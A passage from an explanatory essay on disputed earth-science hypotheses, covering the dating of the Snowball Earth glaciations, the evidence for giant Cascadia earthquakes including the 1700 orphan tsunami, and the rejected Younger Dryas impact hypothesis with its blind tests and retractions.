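| Event | Million years ago | Main places dated |
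|---|---|---|
| Sturtian ice arrives | 717.5 to 716.3 | Yukon, with consistent dates from South China and Arctic Alaska |
| Sturtian ice ends | 659.3 to 658.5 | Australia, north-west Canada, Mongolia |
| Marinoan ice arrives | 649.9 to 639.0 | Namibia, Australia, South China |
| Marinoan ice ends | 636.0 to 634.7 | Namibia, Australia, South China |

Each glaciation ended at the same time on different continents, to within about a million years. The dates are not precise enough to confirm that the ice thawed within 2,000 years, and the start of the Marinoan is still loosely dated. Even so, Hoffman told an interviewer in Nautilus' *Glaciers May Have Covered the Entire Planet—Twice* (2019) that the dates obtained between 2010 and 2014 had persuaded most geologists working on the problem.

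### Local glaciers and a tilted Earth

The dates counted most against the alternative that Eyles and Nicole Januszczak proposed in 2004, which Eyles called a "uniformitarian model". The supercontinent Rodinia was breaking up at the time. They argued that the land on either side of each new rift rose and formed its own glaciers, so the ice came and went as the rifts opened one after another, like a zipper. Eyles put the two main phases at about 750 and 600 million years ago. Rifting did create many of the basins that preserve the deposits, and some supposed glacial beds really are debris flows. But separate uplifts don't explain why glaciers in different places would disappear at the same time, and mountain glaciers don't explain ice at sea level on flat tropical carbonate shelves.

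The Australian geologist George Williams had suggested in 1975 that the Earth's axis was once tilted by more than 54 degrees, compared with about 23 now. Over a year, the poles of such a planet receive more sunlight than the equator, so the tropics could freeze while the poles stayed warm. The seasons would also be extreme, and Williams found signs of strong seasons in the Australian deposits.

Kirschvink objected that no known process could change the tilt so much, but he cited continental drift as a warning against rejecting the idea for that reason alone. His better argument was that on a tilted Earth the warm-water carbonates would have formed at the poles, where they could not have come into contact with the tropical glaciers. Rocks from near the poles with no sign of glaciation would support Williams, but the reconstructed maps show no continents there. The tilt also doesn't explain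 why the ice ended everywhere at once, under very high carbon dioxide.

### Whether the ocean froze completely

Geologists now broadly accept that ice reached sea level in the tropics during two long glaciations, and that volcanic carbon dioxide ended both. They have not agreed that ice covered the whole ocean, so this hypothesis, too, has been only partly vindicated. *A Great late Ediacaran ice age* describes Earth's surface as "completely or mostly frozen". Kirschvink himself allowed in 1992 for warm "puddles" in the tropical sea.

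The main alternative today is a "slushball", with a belt of open water or thin ice near the equator. Some climate models produce one, and it would make the survival of life easier to explain. *Mid-latitudinal habitable environment for marine eukaryotes during the waning stage* discusses fossils of organisms visible to the naked eye, found in South China in shale between Marinoan glacial beds. The fossils suggest open water, at least at times. But most of the glacial beds may date from the end of the glaciation, when the ice was already retreating, and the 2017 review argues that algae could also have lived in meltwater ponds on the ice.

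Sediment from the Garvellach Islands in Scotland also suggests that there was open water. Origo's *Óriásit tévedtünk a Föld múltjáról* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that researchers at the University of Southampton measured 2,600 yearly layers of Sturtian sediment there and found cycles like those of the modern climate. Their models reproduced such cycles if about 15 percent of the ocean was free of ice. The researchers think these conditions lasted only a few thousand years at a time, so the layers do not contradict a frozen ocean during the rest of the Sturtian. Eos' *Snowball Earth*, published the same month, reports that iron isotopes point to extreme cold, with pockets of salty water at −15°C beneath the ice.

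Hoffman argues against the slushball that it would have ended too soon. Dark open water absorbs heat, so a modest rise in carbon dioxide would have melted the ice gradually, whereas the Sturtian lasted about 57 million years and ended abruptly. The abrupt end favours a snowball, but the length is a problem for both hypotheses. Ta Nea's *«Γη - Χιονόμπαλα»* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, reports calculations that a standard snowball should last only about 4 million years. That fits the Marinoan, for which Astrobiology's *Atmospheres, Climate, Weather* (2026) also gives 4 million years, but the Sturtian was 14 times as long.

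A slightly whiter tropical surface might account for some of the difference. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, and going from 5 to 10 percent takes as much gas as reaching 5 percent. Researchers at the University of Washington propose that seawater reacting with rock on the sea floor removed the gas almost as fast as volcanoes supplied it. Gazeta.ru's *Стало известно, почему Земля оставалась замороженной 56 млн лет* (2026) reports that in the team's simulations this requires reactions 25 to 53 times as fast as today's, which seems hard to achieve in a cold ocean.

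Charlotte Minsky and colleagues at Harvard suggest that the Sturtian was more than one glaciation. In their model, described in Universe Today's *How 'Snowball Earth' Was A Tug-Of-War*, the Earth froze, thawed and froze again as newly exposed Canadian basalt drew carbon dioxide out of the air, until the basalt ran out. This would explain why the Sturtian lasted so long and how oxygen and life lasted through it. But every thaw should have left its own cap carbonate, and according to the 2017 review, nobody has found more than one within either glaciation. Later ice could have scraped away the earlier caps in some places, but probably not on every continent.

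## Giant earthquakes in Cascadia

The dispute over Cascadia, unlike the one over Snowball Earth, affects practical decisions such as where to build a school. The Cascadia subduction zone is a fault about 1,000 kilometres long off the Pacific coast of North America, from southern British Columbia to northern California. In the early 1980s nobody knew of a great earthquake (magnitude 8 or more) on it. By the late 1990s geologists had shown that it produces giant earthquakes, of about magnitude 9, and engineers were designing buildings to withstand the next one.

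In subduction, one of the plates that make up the Earth's outer shell slides beneath another. In Cascadia, the small Juan de Fuca plate slides beneath the North American plate. If the two stick together, the upper plate bends for centuries and then springs back in an earthquake. The largest earthquake ever measured, a magnitude 9.5 in Chile in 1960, happened this way. If the plates don't stick, they creep past each other without earthquakes, which seismologists call aseismic slip.

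### Two hundred years without a great earthquake

Written records in the region begin no earlier than the late eighteenth century, and they mention no great earthquake on the plate boundary. Instruments had detected hardly any small ones there either. Many seismologists of the 1970s and early 1980s therefore thought that the plates were creeping or had stopped converging. Hyndman and Wang (1993) point out that in either case, the historical record would have been an appropriate basis for estimating the region's earthquake risk.

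But two centuries without a great earthquake were weak evidence for creep. If great earthquakes come at random, on average once every τ years, the chance of having none in t years is e^(−t/τ). At an average of one every 500 years, the chance of none in 200 years is 67 percent. A creeping fault would certainly have none, so the likelihood ratio favours creep by only about 1.5. The record was better evidence against frequent earthquakes. Great earthquakes occur about once a century off south-western Japan, and at that rate the chance of none in 200 years is only 14 percent.

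Heaton and Kanamori (1984), in *Seismic Potential Associated with Subduction in the Northwestern United States*, considered a third explanation, that the plates had locked together and would eventually slip in great earthquakes. They first showed that the plates were still converging. Magnetic stripes on the sea floor, the same kind of evidence that had established sea-floor spreading, indicated a rate of 3 to 4 centimetres a year.

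To choose between creep and locking, they compared Cascadia with other subduction zones. Kanamori and Larry Ruff had earlier found that the largest earthquake observed at a subduction zone roughly followed a formula:

M = 7.96 + 0.134V − 0.00889T

M is the magnitude, V is the speed of convergence in centimetres a year, and T is the age of the sinking plate in millions of years. Young plates are buoyant, so they press harder against the plate above. For Cascadia, V is 3.5 and T is 12.5, so the formula gives a magnitude of 8.3, and Heaton and Kanamori put the uncertainty at 0.5. Cascadia's sinking plate also slopes gently, like those in places that have had giant earthquakes.

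The comparison also showed that the lack of small earthquakes in Cascadia, which had seemed reassuring, was evidence that the fault had locked. Creeping subduction zones have plenty of small earthquakes, whereas zones capable of giant ones often go almost completely quiet between them. The San Andreas fault in California behaves the same way. "The quiet areas are the most dangerous," Heaton said in the Los Angeles Times' *Northwest In for a Monster Quake?* in 1987.

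Heaton and Kanamori admitted that they could not completely rule out creep. Their formula also shared a weakness with the argument they opposed, since it relied on the largest earthquakes in other short records. For north-eastern Japan, where the plate is about 130 million years old and converges at 8 to 9 centimetres a year, the formula gives a maximum magnitude of about 7.9. That fault produced a magnitude 9 earthquake in 2011. Heaton and Kanamori were right to take the danger in Cascadia seriously, but their formula was a poor guide to its size.

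### The nuclear plant

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a power utility, had a practical reason to want an answer, because it had a partly built nuclear plant in western Washington on which it had suspended construction in 1983. Heaton and Kanamori adapted their earthquake map from one of the utility's documents. In August 1984, two months after their paper appeared, Davis, Coombs and colleagues gave the utility a report, *Juan de Fuca/North American Plate Convergence* (1984), that included a case for aseismic subduction, in which one plate slides under another without large earthquakes. One of them worked for the utility, which is a reason for caution about the report, but the question was still open, partly because a very young plate is hot and might be too soft to stick.

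The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, partly funded *Estimation of strong ground motions from hypothetical earthquakes* (1986), in which Heaton and Stephen Hartzell calculated how hard a giant earthquake would shake the region. It also cooperated with the USGS on Atwater and Hemphill-Haley's *Recurrence intervals for great earthquakes of the past 3,500 years* (1997). Comparisons alone could not settle the matter, and Heaton and Kanamori acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of either prehistoric earthquakes or creep.

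### Drowned marshes and ghost forests

In the tidal marshes, USGS geologist Brian Atwater found direct evidence of earthquakes. While a subduction fault stays locked, the coast above it can slowly rise, and when the fault breaks, the coast drops within minutes. In *Evidence for great Holocene earthquakes along the outer coast of Washington state*, Atwater (1987) reported that tidal mud had buried well-vegetated land at least six times in the past 7,000 years. Each time, the land had probably dropped suddenly, by 0.5 to 2 metres. Sheets of sand covered at least three of the buried soils, as expected if a tsunami had followed.

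A great earthquake explains both the drowned marsh and the sheet of sand, whereas a slow rise in sea level would not leave the sand and a storm would not lower the land. Atwater wrote only that the events "may have been" earthquakes on the plate boundary, though. The case grew stronger as geologists found traces, from California to British Columbia, of an event about 300 years ago.

Some of those traces are ghost forests, stands of dead trees in what are now tidal marshes. Salt water killed the trees after the ground beneath them sank. By 1995 researchers had used radiocarbon and tree rings to date the event to within a decade or two of 1700. The dates were not precise enough to distinguish one magnitude 9 earthquake from a series of magnitude 8 earthquakes over several years. The difference matters because a magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8 earthquake.

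### The orphan tsunami

Japanese officials, merchants and villagers recorded a tsunami in January 1700 that had no obvious cause. At Kuwagasaki the water destroyed 13 houses and started a fire that burned 20 more. A merchant noted that no earthquake had occurred, according to *The Orphan Tsunami of 1700* (Atwater, Musumi-Rokkaku and colleagues, 2015), which calls the tsunami an orphan because nobody knew which earthquake had caused it.

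Satake, Shimazaki and colleagues (1996), in *Time and size of a giant earthquake in Cascadia*, looked for the parent by elimination:

- **A storm.** Typhoons reach Japan from August to October, and the weather in central Japan was sunny or cloudy on those days. The waves were also fairly uniform, 2 to 3 metres high at places up to 1,000 kilometres apart.
- **South America.** People there wrote down large earthquakes. Those of 1687, 1730 and 1751 appear in both South American and Japanese records, but there is no South American record of one in January 1700.
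- **Kamchatka.** Waves from there should shrink as they travel south-west along the Japanese coast, as they did in 1952.
- **Alaska.** Tsunamis from Alaska are mostly small in Japan because of the direction in which they spread. The earthquake would have needed a magnitude of 9.3 or 9.4, and nobody had found traces of one that recent.

The case against Kamchatka was weaker than the case against South America, because written earthquake records in Kamchatka begin only in 1737. Elimination also works only if the list of candidates is complete. But Satake and colleagues had further support, because geologists had already found evidence of a large earthquake in Cascadia at about the right time.

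They could then work out when the earthquake had happened. The earliest recorded waves reached Japan around midnight at the end of 27 January, which is 15:00 Greenwich time. In the open ocean, a tsunami travels at √(gd), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the depth of the water. At a depth of 4 kilometres this is about 710 kilometres an hour, so the crossing from Cascadia takes about 10 hours. Subtracting 10 hours gives 05:00 Greenwich time on 27 January, or 21:00 on 26 January in Cascadia.

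Researchers inferred the earthquake's magnitude from the height of the waves in Japan. In a preliminary computer simulation, a magnitude 8 earthquake in Cascadia produced waves of only 0.3 metres in Japan, which villagers could easily have missed at night. A magnitude 9 earthquake, breaking the whole length of the fault, produced waves of 2 metres. A tsunami that crossed the Pacific in the opposite direction in 1994 supported the estimate for magnitude 8, when a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near Japan sent waves of 0.3 metres or less to the American coast. A series of magnitude 8 earthquakes therefore could not explain the damage in Japan.

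Researchers then tested the date using the trees in the ghost forests, which should have died that winter if the proposed link was correct. A ring from 1701 would have refuted it. Live Science's *Mystery of 18th-Century Tsunami Solved* reports that tree-ring analysis in 1997 placed the disaster between August 1699 and May 1700. Earlier dating had left a range of 20 to 40 years. If the tsunami had come from somewhere else, a ten-month window within that range would have had a 2 to 4 percent chance of including its date.

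In *Japanese Tsunami Records from the January 1700 Earthquake*, Tsuji, Ueda and Satake (1998) examined the reliability of the original documents. Later simulations used a more detailed model of the fault, and the USGS now estimates the earthquake's magnitude at 8.7 to 9.2.

### Indigenous accounts

Indigenous people from northern California to British Columbia have oral traditions of a great earthquake and a flood from the sea. Heaton and the geologist Parke Snavely discussed these traditions in 1985, two years before Atwater reported the buried marshes. According to some of them, the earthquake struck on a winter night.

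Indigenous stories that place the earthquake on a winter night agree with the date Satake and colleagues worked out from Japanese records, the evening of 26 January 1700. A randomly chosen moment falls on a winter night about 15 percent of the time, so the agreement has a likelihood ratio of roughly 7 if the stories describe this earthquake. The ratio is lower if they combine memories of several earthquakes, which is possible because nobody can date the stories independently. Even so, they provide a human account of shaking and flooding together, which marshes cannot. They also show that the argument from a quiet history was flawed, because it counted only written records.

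### The record on the sea floor

In south-western Washington, geologists have found evidence of seven great earthquakes in the past 3,500 years (University of Washington, 1999). To look further back, they use turbidites, layers of sand and mud that underwater landslides and sediment flows leave on the sea floor. Goldfinger (2011) describes turbidites going back about 9,800 years, with an average interval of 500 to 530 years in the north. In the south, he also found about 22 thinner layers, which may record smaller earthquakes.

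Storms and floods can also set off the flows that leave turbidites, so a single turbidite is weak evidence of an earthquake. Geologists look for signs that many flows happened at once. If two undersea channels each contain 13 layers, and the channel where they join also contains 13 rather than 26, the flows probably came down both channels at the same time. Geologists have also matched layers hundreds of kilometres apart by their appearance.

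Atwater became a critic of this evidence. In 2014 he and his colleagues reexamined cores that other scientists had collected off Washington in the 1960s and 1970s for different purposes. Eos reports that he found little record of turbidites in these northern cores, although earthquakes along the whole fault should have left them there. According to USGS's *Earthquake Plot Thickens in Pacific Northwest*, the critics accepted that giant earthquakes recur but doubted that geologists could determine their size and frequency so precisely from the sea floor.

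*Turbidite correlation for paleoseismology* (Nieminski, Sylvester and colleagues, 2024) tested the matching with an algorithm that stretches and squeezes one core's record to fit another's. Only a small number of real pairs matched better than randomly stacked layers did. This removes much of the support that visual matching had seemed to give to the idea that the layers came from the same earthquakes. It doesn't rule that out, because one earthquake can leave different-looking layers in different places. *Sensitivity testing of marine turbidite age estimates along the Cascadia subduction zone* (Staisch, 2024) found that updating the radiocarbon corrections usually made the ages of supposedly matching layers more scattered.

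In *Widespread abyssal turbidites record megathrust earthquake-triggered landslides and coseismic deformation* (January 2026), Hill, Watt and colleagues reported better evidence for what had caused the layers. They sent underwater vehicles to a site at the foot of the continental slope off northern California. No canyon carries river sediment from the coast to this site, so storms and floods are much less likely causes. The team traced at least five buried landslide deposits outwards to where they graded into turbidites.

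The dates also seem to match those of layers along the rest of the fault. However, radiocarbon dating can't distinguish one earthquake from two that struck a few years apart, so the match doesn't prove that the whole fault broke at once each time. Goldfinger has more recently proposed that earthquakes in Cascadia sometimes trigger others on the San Andreas fault (ECO Magazine, *Cascadia and San Andreas Faults May Be Seismically Linked*). That idea also depends on matching turbidites, but between the two faults.

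### The chance of another in fifty years

USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* (2025) uses an average interval of about 500 years for earthquakes that break the whole fault. If the fault has no memory of when it last broke, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

With t = 50 and τ = 500, P is 9.5 percent, which the USGS rounds to 10. A second method accounts for the time since 1700, during which strain has been building. The table gives both estimates. The "no memory" figure for southern Cascadia is calculated from the same formula.

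| Earthquake | Average interval | Chance in 50 years, no memory | Chance in 50 years, allowing for time since 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About magnitude 9, whole fault | About 500 years | 10% | 15% |
| Magnitude 8 or more, southern Cascadia | 300 to 350 years | 13 to 15% | About 30% |

The figures for the south are less certain because they depend on smaller earthquakes whose frequency is hard to establish. The USGS also says it isn't clear how to apply the second method where earthquakes vary so much in size.

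The turbidite dispute has only a modest effect on the 10 percent figure. The chance would be 12 percent if the true average interval were 400 years, and 7 percent if it were 650 years. Coastal soils also support the 500-year estimate, although the intervals between the seven earthquakes in Washington range from a few centuries to a millennium. Even if some of the supposed giant earthquakes were clusters of magnitude 8 ones, any given stretch of coast would still have a great earthquake about every 500 years.

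### What builders and planners did

According to minutes published by the USGS, Atwater, Heaton and Kanamori presented their work to the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council in April 1987, shortly before Atwater's marsh paper appeared. Construction practices changed within about a decade. *1700 Japan tsunami linked to massive North American quake*, from innovations report, says that under standards adopted since 1996, engineers have tried to design buildings in the region to withstand giant earthquakes. Officials also drew up tsunami evacuation maps, and in the late 1990s Oregon designed a road sign for tsunami zones that later became an international symbol.

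By 1996 the engineers had evidence of repeated sudden sinking along the coast, and land surveys showed that the coast was being squeezed, as expected if the fault was locked. They also knew the same mechanism had produced giant earthquakes elsewhere. They did not yet have the 1997 tree-ring dates, and no instrument had ever recorded a great earthquake on the Cascadia fault. Specialists still disagreed about the maximum size. One estimate, from a comparison of subduction zones, was about magnitude 9.5, and another, from a study published in 1995, was about 8.

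The engineers did not need to know when the next earthquake would come. A typical building lasts roughly fifty years, so a new one in Cascadia has about a one in ten chance of having to withstand a giant earthquake. USGS's *Muddy forecast*, a chapter of *The Orphan Tsunami of 1700*, advises planning for magnitude 9 to leave a margin of safety, even though the next great earthquake may be smaller.

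## The Younger Dryas impact and other catastrophic hypotheses that geologists rejected

Better dating, which strengthened the case for giant earthquakes in Cascadia, has weakened the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid caused the Younger Dryas. This return to nearly glacial cold around the North Atlantic began about 12,900 years ago and lasted about 1,200 years.

*Evidence for an extraterrestrial impact 12,900 years ago* (Firestone, West and colleagues, 2007) starts from a black, carbon-rich layer at about 50 sites in North America. The bones of mammoths and other extinct animals occur only below this layer, as do the stone tools of the Clovis people, hunters known for their grooved spear points. Richard Firestone, a nuclear physicist, and his 25 co-authors proposed that an impact had contributed to the Younger Dryas cooling, the extinctions and the end of the Clovis culture. In the summary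 given by Boslough (2012), a critic, one or more large, low-density objects exploded over the Laurentide Ice Sheet, which covered most of Canada, and the shock wave destabilised the ice.

The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis was worth considering, because by 2007 most specialists accepted that an impact had caused one mass extinction, and the main explanation of the Younger Dryas had gaps. In that explanation, meltwater from the ice sheet poured into the Atlantic and weakened the currents that carry heat north. Green, Baldini and colleagues (2025), in *A possible volcanic origin for the Greenland ice core Pt anomaly*, acknowledge that the water's source and route are still unclear after decades of research. But they point out that similar cold spells occurred as earlier ice ages ended, and many times during the last one. A cause that can recur, such as meltwater, therefore had a higher prior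 probability than a rare impact.

### Spherules and nanodiamonds

Magnetic spherules are iron-rich balls, mostly a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Impacts make them, but so do volcanoes, coal fires and the steady fall of cosmic dust. They are evidence of an impact only if they are much more common in the boundary layer than elsewhere. Firestone and colleagues reported that they were. The spherules were too rich in titanium to match any known meteorite, so the team suggested an unidentified source on Earth or an unknown type of impactor.

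In 2009 the archaeologist Todd Surovell and his colleagues examined seven sites, two of which Firestone's team had studied, and could not reproduce the peaks. In 2012 Malcolm LeCompte and colleagues re-examined three of the seven and found plenty of spherules. They said Surovell's team had not followed the original procedure. Surovell answered that proponents had changed the procedure after his study and then criticised him for not using the new one.

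*A Blind Test of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis* (Holliday, Surovell and Johnson, 2016) describes a better test. In 2007 the geoarchaeologist Vance Holliday met James and Douglas Kennett, two of Firestone's co-authors, at Lubbock Lake in Texas, where the layers closely resemble those at the original Clovis site, 120 kilometres away. They took six samples, labelled them with random numbers, and sent half of each sample to Surovell and half to James Kennett. Walter Alvarez, who co-proposed the end-Cretaceous impact hypothesis, compared Kennett's results with the ages of the layers.

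Neither laboratory found a peak in the layer dating to the proposed impact. Kennett's laboratory found one in the top sample, which had 100 to 10,000 times as many spherules as the others and also the most nanodiamonds. But that sample is at most 11,500 years old, which makes it at least 1,300 years too young to date from the impact. Kennett never published the results, which became public because the excavation permit required a report to the state of Texas.

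Proponents objected that the samples, at up to 9 centimetres, were too thick to catch a thin layer, but their own studies used samples as thick as 30 centimetres. A thick sample could dilute a peak but not move it to a much younger layer. A better objection is that nobody dated the sampled trench directly. Holliday's team inferred its age by matching its layers to dated ones up to 75 metres away, although the stone tools and animal bones at the site support the match.

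The two laboratories may have disagreed about the top sample because they counted different kinds of grains as spherules. In 2007 Allen West, another of Firestone's co-authors, circulated pictures of smooth, round grains as typical spherules. In his 2010 instructions, he also included rough and teardrop-shaped grains. Photographs of grains from Lubbock Lake show very few spherules by the 2007 standard, but nearly every photograph contains some by the 2010 standard.

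Nanodiamonds are diamonds a few millionths of a millimetre across. In 2009 Kennett's group reported finding them in the boundary layer at three sites and nowhere above or below it. The most important were lonsdaleite, a rare hexagonal kind that geologists associate with impacts. In 2010 the physicist Tyrone Daulton and colleagues found no diamonds in material from the same layer, and concluded that Kennett's group had mistaken clumps of graphene, a sheet-like form of carbon, for lonsdaleite. Other researchers reported nanodiamonds near the boundary at Bull Creek in Oklahoma, but also found many in sediment less than 3,000 years old.

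### Platinum

The best evidence for the hypothesis came from outsiders. In 2013 Michail Petaev and colleagues at Harvard found a spike of platinum in Greenland ice from about the start of the Younger Dryas. *Widespread platinum anomaly documented at the Younger Dryas onset* (Moore, West and colleagues, 2017) then reported platinum peaks at 11 sites in six US states. The peaks averaged 6 parts per billion, compared with 0.3 in the sediment above and below.

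The platinum spike is real, but its timing doesn't fit an impact that started the cooling. Green and colleagues compared the Greenland ice cores on a single timescale and found that the platinum peaked about 45 years after the cooling began, as three earlier studies had found. Platinum levels stayed high for about 14 years and reached their maximum 11 years after they first rose. Dust from an impact should be most abundant at the start. In 2017 Moore's team had attributed the duration to dust staying in the stratosphere, which could explain a slow decline but not a slow rise.

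The ice also has a much lower ratio of iridium to platinum than ordinary meteorites do. Petaev's team suggested an unusual iron meteorite as the source. Green and colleagues suggest a fissure eruption in Iceland instead, because gases from some undersea volcanoes contain metals in similar proportions. They have not identified the eruption, so this is only a plausible alternative. They also tested ash from the Laacher See, a German volcano that erupted at about the right time, and ruled it out because the ash contained too little platinum.

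In May 2026, *Correction* (Moore, West and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the 2017 paper's strongest claim, that an impact was the most plausible source of the platinum. It calls an impact "one possible explanation" and states that the study cannot identify the source.

Nana Yobo, Brandon and colleagues (2026), in *Volcanic forcing of global climate cooling at the Younger Dryas onset*, looked for evidence of an impact in sediment from Page-Ladson, a well-dated sinkhole in Florida. They measured the ratio of two osmium isotopes, which is low in meteorites and in volcanic material from the Earth's mantle but higher in most of the crust. The ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.51 at the start of the Younger Dryas. A typical meteorite would also have added iridium, platinum and related metals in roughly the same proportions as it contained, but the proportions in the sediment resembled those in volcanic gas.

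This is good evidence that the osmium did not come from a typical meteorite, but weaker evidence that volcanoes caused the cooling. A sample 9 centimetres lower had a ratio of 0.39, a larger drop, and Nana Yobo's team attributes such layers to other eruptions. If those eruptions did not start the Younger Dryas, the one at the boundary may not have either.

### Shocked quartz and fire

Shocked quartz would be much stronger evidence than spherules or platinum. In 2024 Moore and colleagues reported shock-fractured quartz from the eastern United States in *Airbursts and Cratering Impacts*, a journal that proponents had founded. In September 2025 James Kennett and colleagues reported shocked quartz from three sites farther west in *PLOS One*. SciTechDaily's *What Really Killed the Mammoths?* (2025), a university press release, names the sites as Murray Springs in Arizona, Blackwater Draw in New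 Mexico and Arlington Canyon in California.

*PLOS One* retracted the 2025 paper five months later. In the *Retraction* (2026), the editors objected that the team had left out some of the available radiocarbon samples, and that the dates it did use ranged from centuries before the start of the Younger Dryas to centuries after. The team had also sampled only part of each section, so nobody could tell whether shocked quartz was just as common at other depths. The editors did not dispute that the quartz was shocked. Eight authors disagreed with the retraction.

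Proponents also claim that the impact set off enormous fires. In 2018 Wendy Wolbach and colleagues estimated that these burned about 9 percent of the plant matter on land. They relied on charcoal in lake sediments and on Greenland ice containing ammonium, which can come from forest fires. But in 2009 Jennifer Marlon and colleagues had examined 35 lake records from North America and found no continent-wide burst of fire at the time of the proposed impact. Charcoal also peaks at the end of the Younger Dryas, though nobody proposes an impact then.

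Wolbach's team replied that their peaks were in the 99th percentile. By definition, one sample in every hundred is, so a long record will contain many. They conceded that charcoal alone could not show what had caused the fires. The dispute about ammonium is easier to judge. The average level of ammonium mostly reflects emissions from soil, but Wolbach's team took a rise in it as a sign of huge fires. The researchers who measured the ammonium had used short spikes to count fires, and found relatively few at the start of the Younger Dryas.

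### Why the date of the layer matters

All these markers can form without a catastrophe, so the hypothesis depends on showing that they peaked everywhere at the same time, as fallout from a single event would. In 2014 David Meltzer and colleagues reviewed 29 sites that proponents had cited and concluded that only three had a layer securely dated to the start of the Younger Dryas. Kennett's group replied in 2015 with a statistical analysis of 23 sites and argued that their dates were all consistent with a single event between 12,835 and 12,735 years ago.

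A match between a layer's date and the proposed impact is weak evidence when the date is imprecise. The analysis dated the layer at Barber Creek in North Carolina to 12,865 years ago, give or take 535. Suppose a layer unrelated to any impact could have formed at any time in a 3,000-year stretch of sediment. With a 535-year margin of error, it would have about a 36 percent chance of seeming to match an event 12,800 years ago, so a match has a likelihood ratio below 3. With a 50-year margin, the chance would be 3 percent and the ratio about 30.

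Some of the dates also conflict with the hypothesis. Holliday and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that charcoal from below the supposed impact layer at Barber Creek is only about 12,480 years old. Unless the charcoal moved, the layer above it is more than 300 years too young.

Kennett's group listed nine more sites that had few useful dates or none, and assigned them to the Younger Dryas boundary (YDB) partly because they contained the markers. This reasoning is circular, because those sites could equally be evidence that the markers occur at other times. Wolbach's team later said that the group had "never claimed that these definitely are YDB sites". But the group had written in the supplement to its 2015 paper that "a wide range of evidence indicates that all nine are YDB sites", so the critics were right about this.

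Dating also undermined a 2025 paper on sea-floor cores from Baffin Bay, between Greenland and Canada. According to PLOS One's *Retraction* (2026), published the same day as the quartz paper's retraction, the recommended method of calibrating the radiocarbon dates puts them outside the Younger Dryas. Experts whom the editors consulted also found that some supposed fragments of impact spherules were foraminifera shells.

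### The refutation and the replies

In 2021 the physicist Martin Sweatman reviewed the evidence and concluded it strongly supported an impact. The geologist James Powell went further and accused scientists of rejecting the hypothesis prematurely. Holliday, Daulton and colleagues concluded the opposite in *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)* (2023). Their co-author Petaev had discovered the platinum in Greenland. Sweatman, Powell and West published a "rejection" of this "alleged refutation" in 2024, and Holliday's group replied with a rebuttal.

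Much of the argument is about whether proponents have answered their critics. Holliday and colleagues reviewed the papers Sweatman had cited as answers and found that several dealt with major criticisms in a sentence or two. The most important criticism is that nobody has closely sampled thousands of years of continuous sediment to see how often the markers occur together. Wolbach's team called a version of this criticism inaccurate and cited the 23 dated sites. That doesn't answer the criticism, because those sites were sampled mainly around one layer and can't show what the other layers contain.

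Proponents reasonably argue that a single impact would explain all the markers, whereas their critics attribute the carbon spherules to fungi, the platinum to a volcano and the charcoal to ordinary fires. This argument would be persuasive if the markers reliably occurred together at one well-dated level, but at Lubbock Lake they occurred together at a level of the wrong age.

The word "refutation" is slightly too strong, because no amount of sampling could prove that nothing exploded over North America 12,900 years ago. But an explosion too small to leave a clear trace would not have changed the climate or wiped out the mammoths.

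Firestone and colleagues recognised that damage across a continent would require a comet more than 4 kilometres wide. To explain the missing crater, they suggested that the comet had broken up before it arrived, or that thick ice had absorbed the impact. An unbroken comet of that size could not have exploded harmlessly high in the air. If it was about as dense as water, it had some 2,700 tonnes of mass per square metre of cross-section, compared with about 10 tonnes for the atmosphere above a square metre of ground, so the air would hardly have slowed it. Pieces 50 metres wide could have burst in the air, but it would take about 500,000 of them to match the comet's mass, and they would have to have spread out before reaching the Earth.

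In 2018 researchers reported a crater 31 kilometres wide under the Hiawatha Glacier in north-west Greenland. They could not date it directly but thought it might be geologically young, and proponents of the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis hoped it was the missing crater. In 2022 Gavin Kenny and colleagues dated shocked zircon crystals and sand that meltwater had carried out from under the ice, and found that the crater was about 58 million years old.

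In 2021 several proponents made a similar claim about Tall el-Hammam, a Bronze Age city in Jordan. They argued that an explosion in the air had destroyed it about 3,600 years ago, and suggested that the event might have inspired the biblical story of Sodom. The editors of *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2025. Their *Retraction Note* (2025) cites critics who had found errors in the mineral analysis, and others who had shown that the comparison with the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia relied on exaggerated figures. Eleven of the 21 authors disagreed with the retraction, nine did not respond and one had died. The retraction does not test the Younger Dryas hypothesis, but it is a reason to want independent checks when the same researchers identify similar markers elsewhere.

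### Comparison with the end-Cretaceous impact

The markers resemble those that convinced geologists of the end-Cretaceous impact, but they have fared very differently under testing.

| Test | End-Cretaceous impact | Younger Dryas impact |
|---|---|---|
| Blind samples | Six laboratories found one clear iridium peak at Gubbio, at the boundary | Neither laboratory found a peak at the boundary at Lubbock Lake, and one found a peak in a younger layer |
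| Timing | Crater, debris and extinction agree within the limits of dating | Many layers are poorly dated, and the Greenland platinum came after the cooling began |
| Shocked quartz | Many sites, with smaller grains farther from the crater | Reported by proponents in 2024 and 2025, with the 2025 paper since retracted |
| Crater | Chicxulub, identified 11 years after the 1980 paper | None |
| Scenario | One asteroid roughly 10 kilometres wide | Has changed repeatedly |

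The comparison is slightly unfair on timing, since nobody could detect a 45-year gap in rocks 66 million years old. The lack of a crater was not a serious objection to the Alvarez hypothesis in the 1980s either. But Meteor Crater is about four times as old as the Younger Dryas and still well preserved, so erosion does not easily explain why a crater this young would be missing. An ice sheet might have shielded the ground, however.

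The scenario has also become harder to test. In 2001 Firestone and a colleague blamed radiation from a supernova, and in 2007 his team proposed explosions over the ice sheet. By 2019, when *Sedimentary record from Patagonia, southern Chile supports cosmic-impact triggering of biomass burning* was published, proponents claimed that fragments had struck four continents and left a layer over about 50 million square kilometres. The Chilean site grew warmer while the north cooled. A change in the Atlantic currents would produce this contrast, because heat that no longer flows north stays in the south, but dust blocking the Sun would cool both hemispheres.

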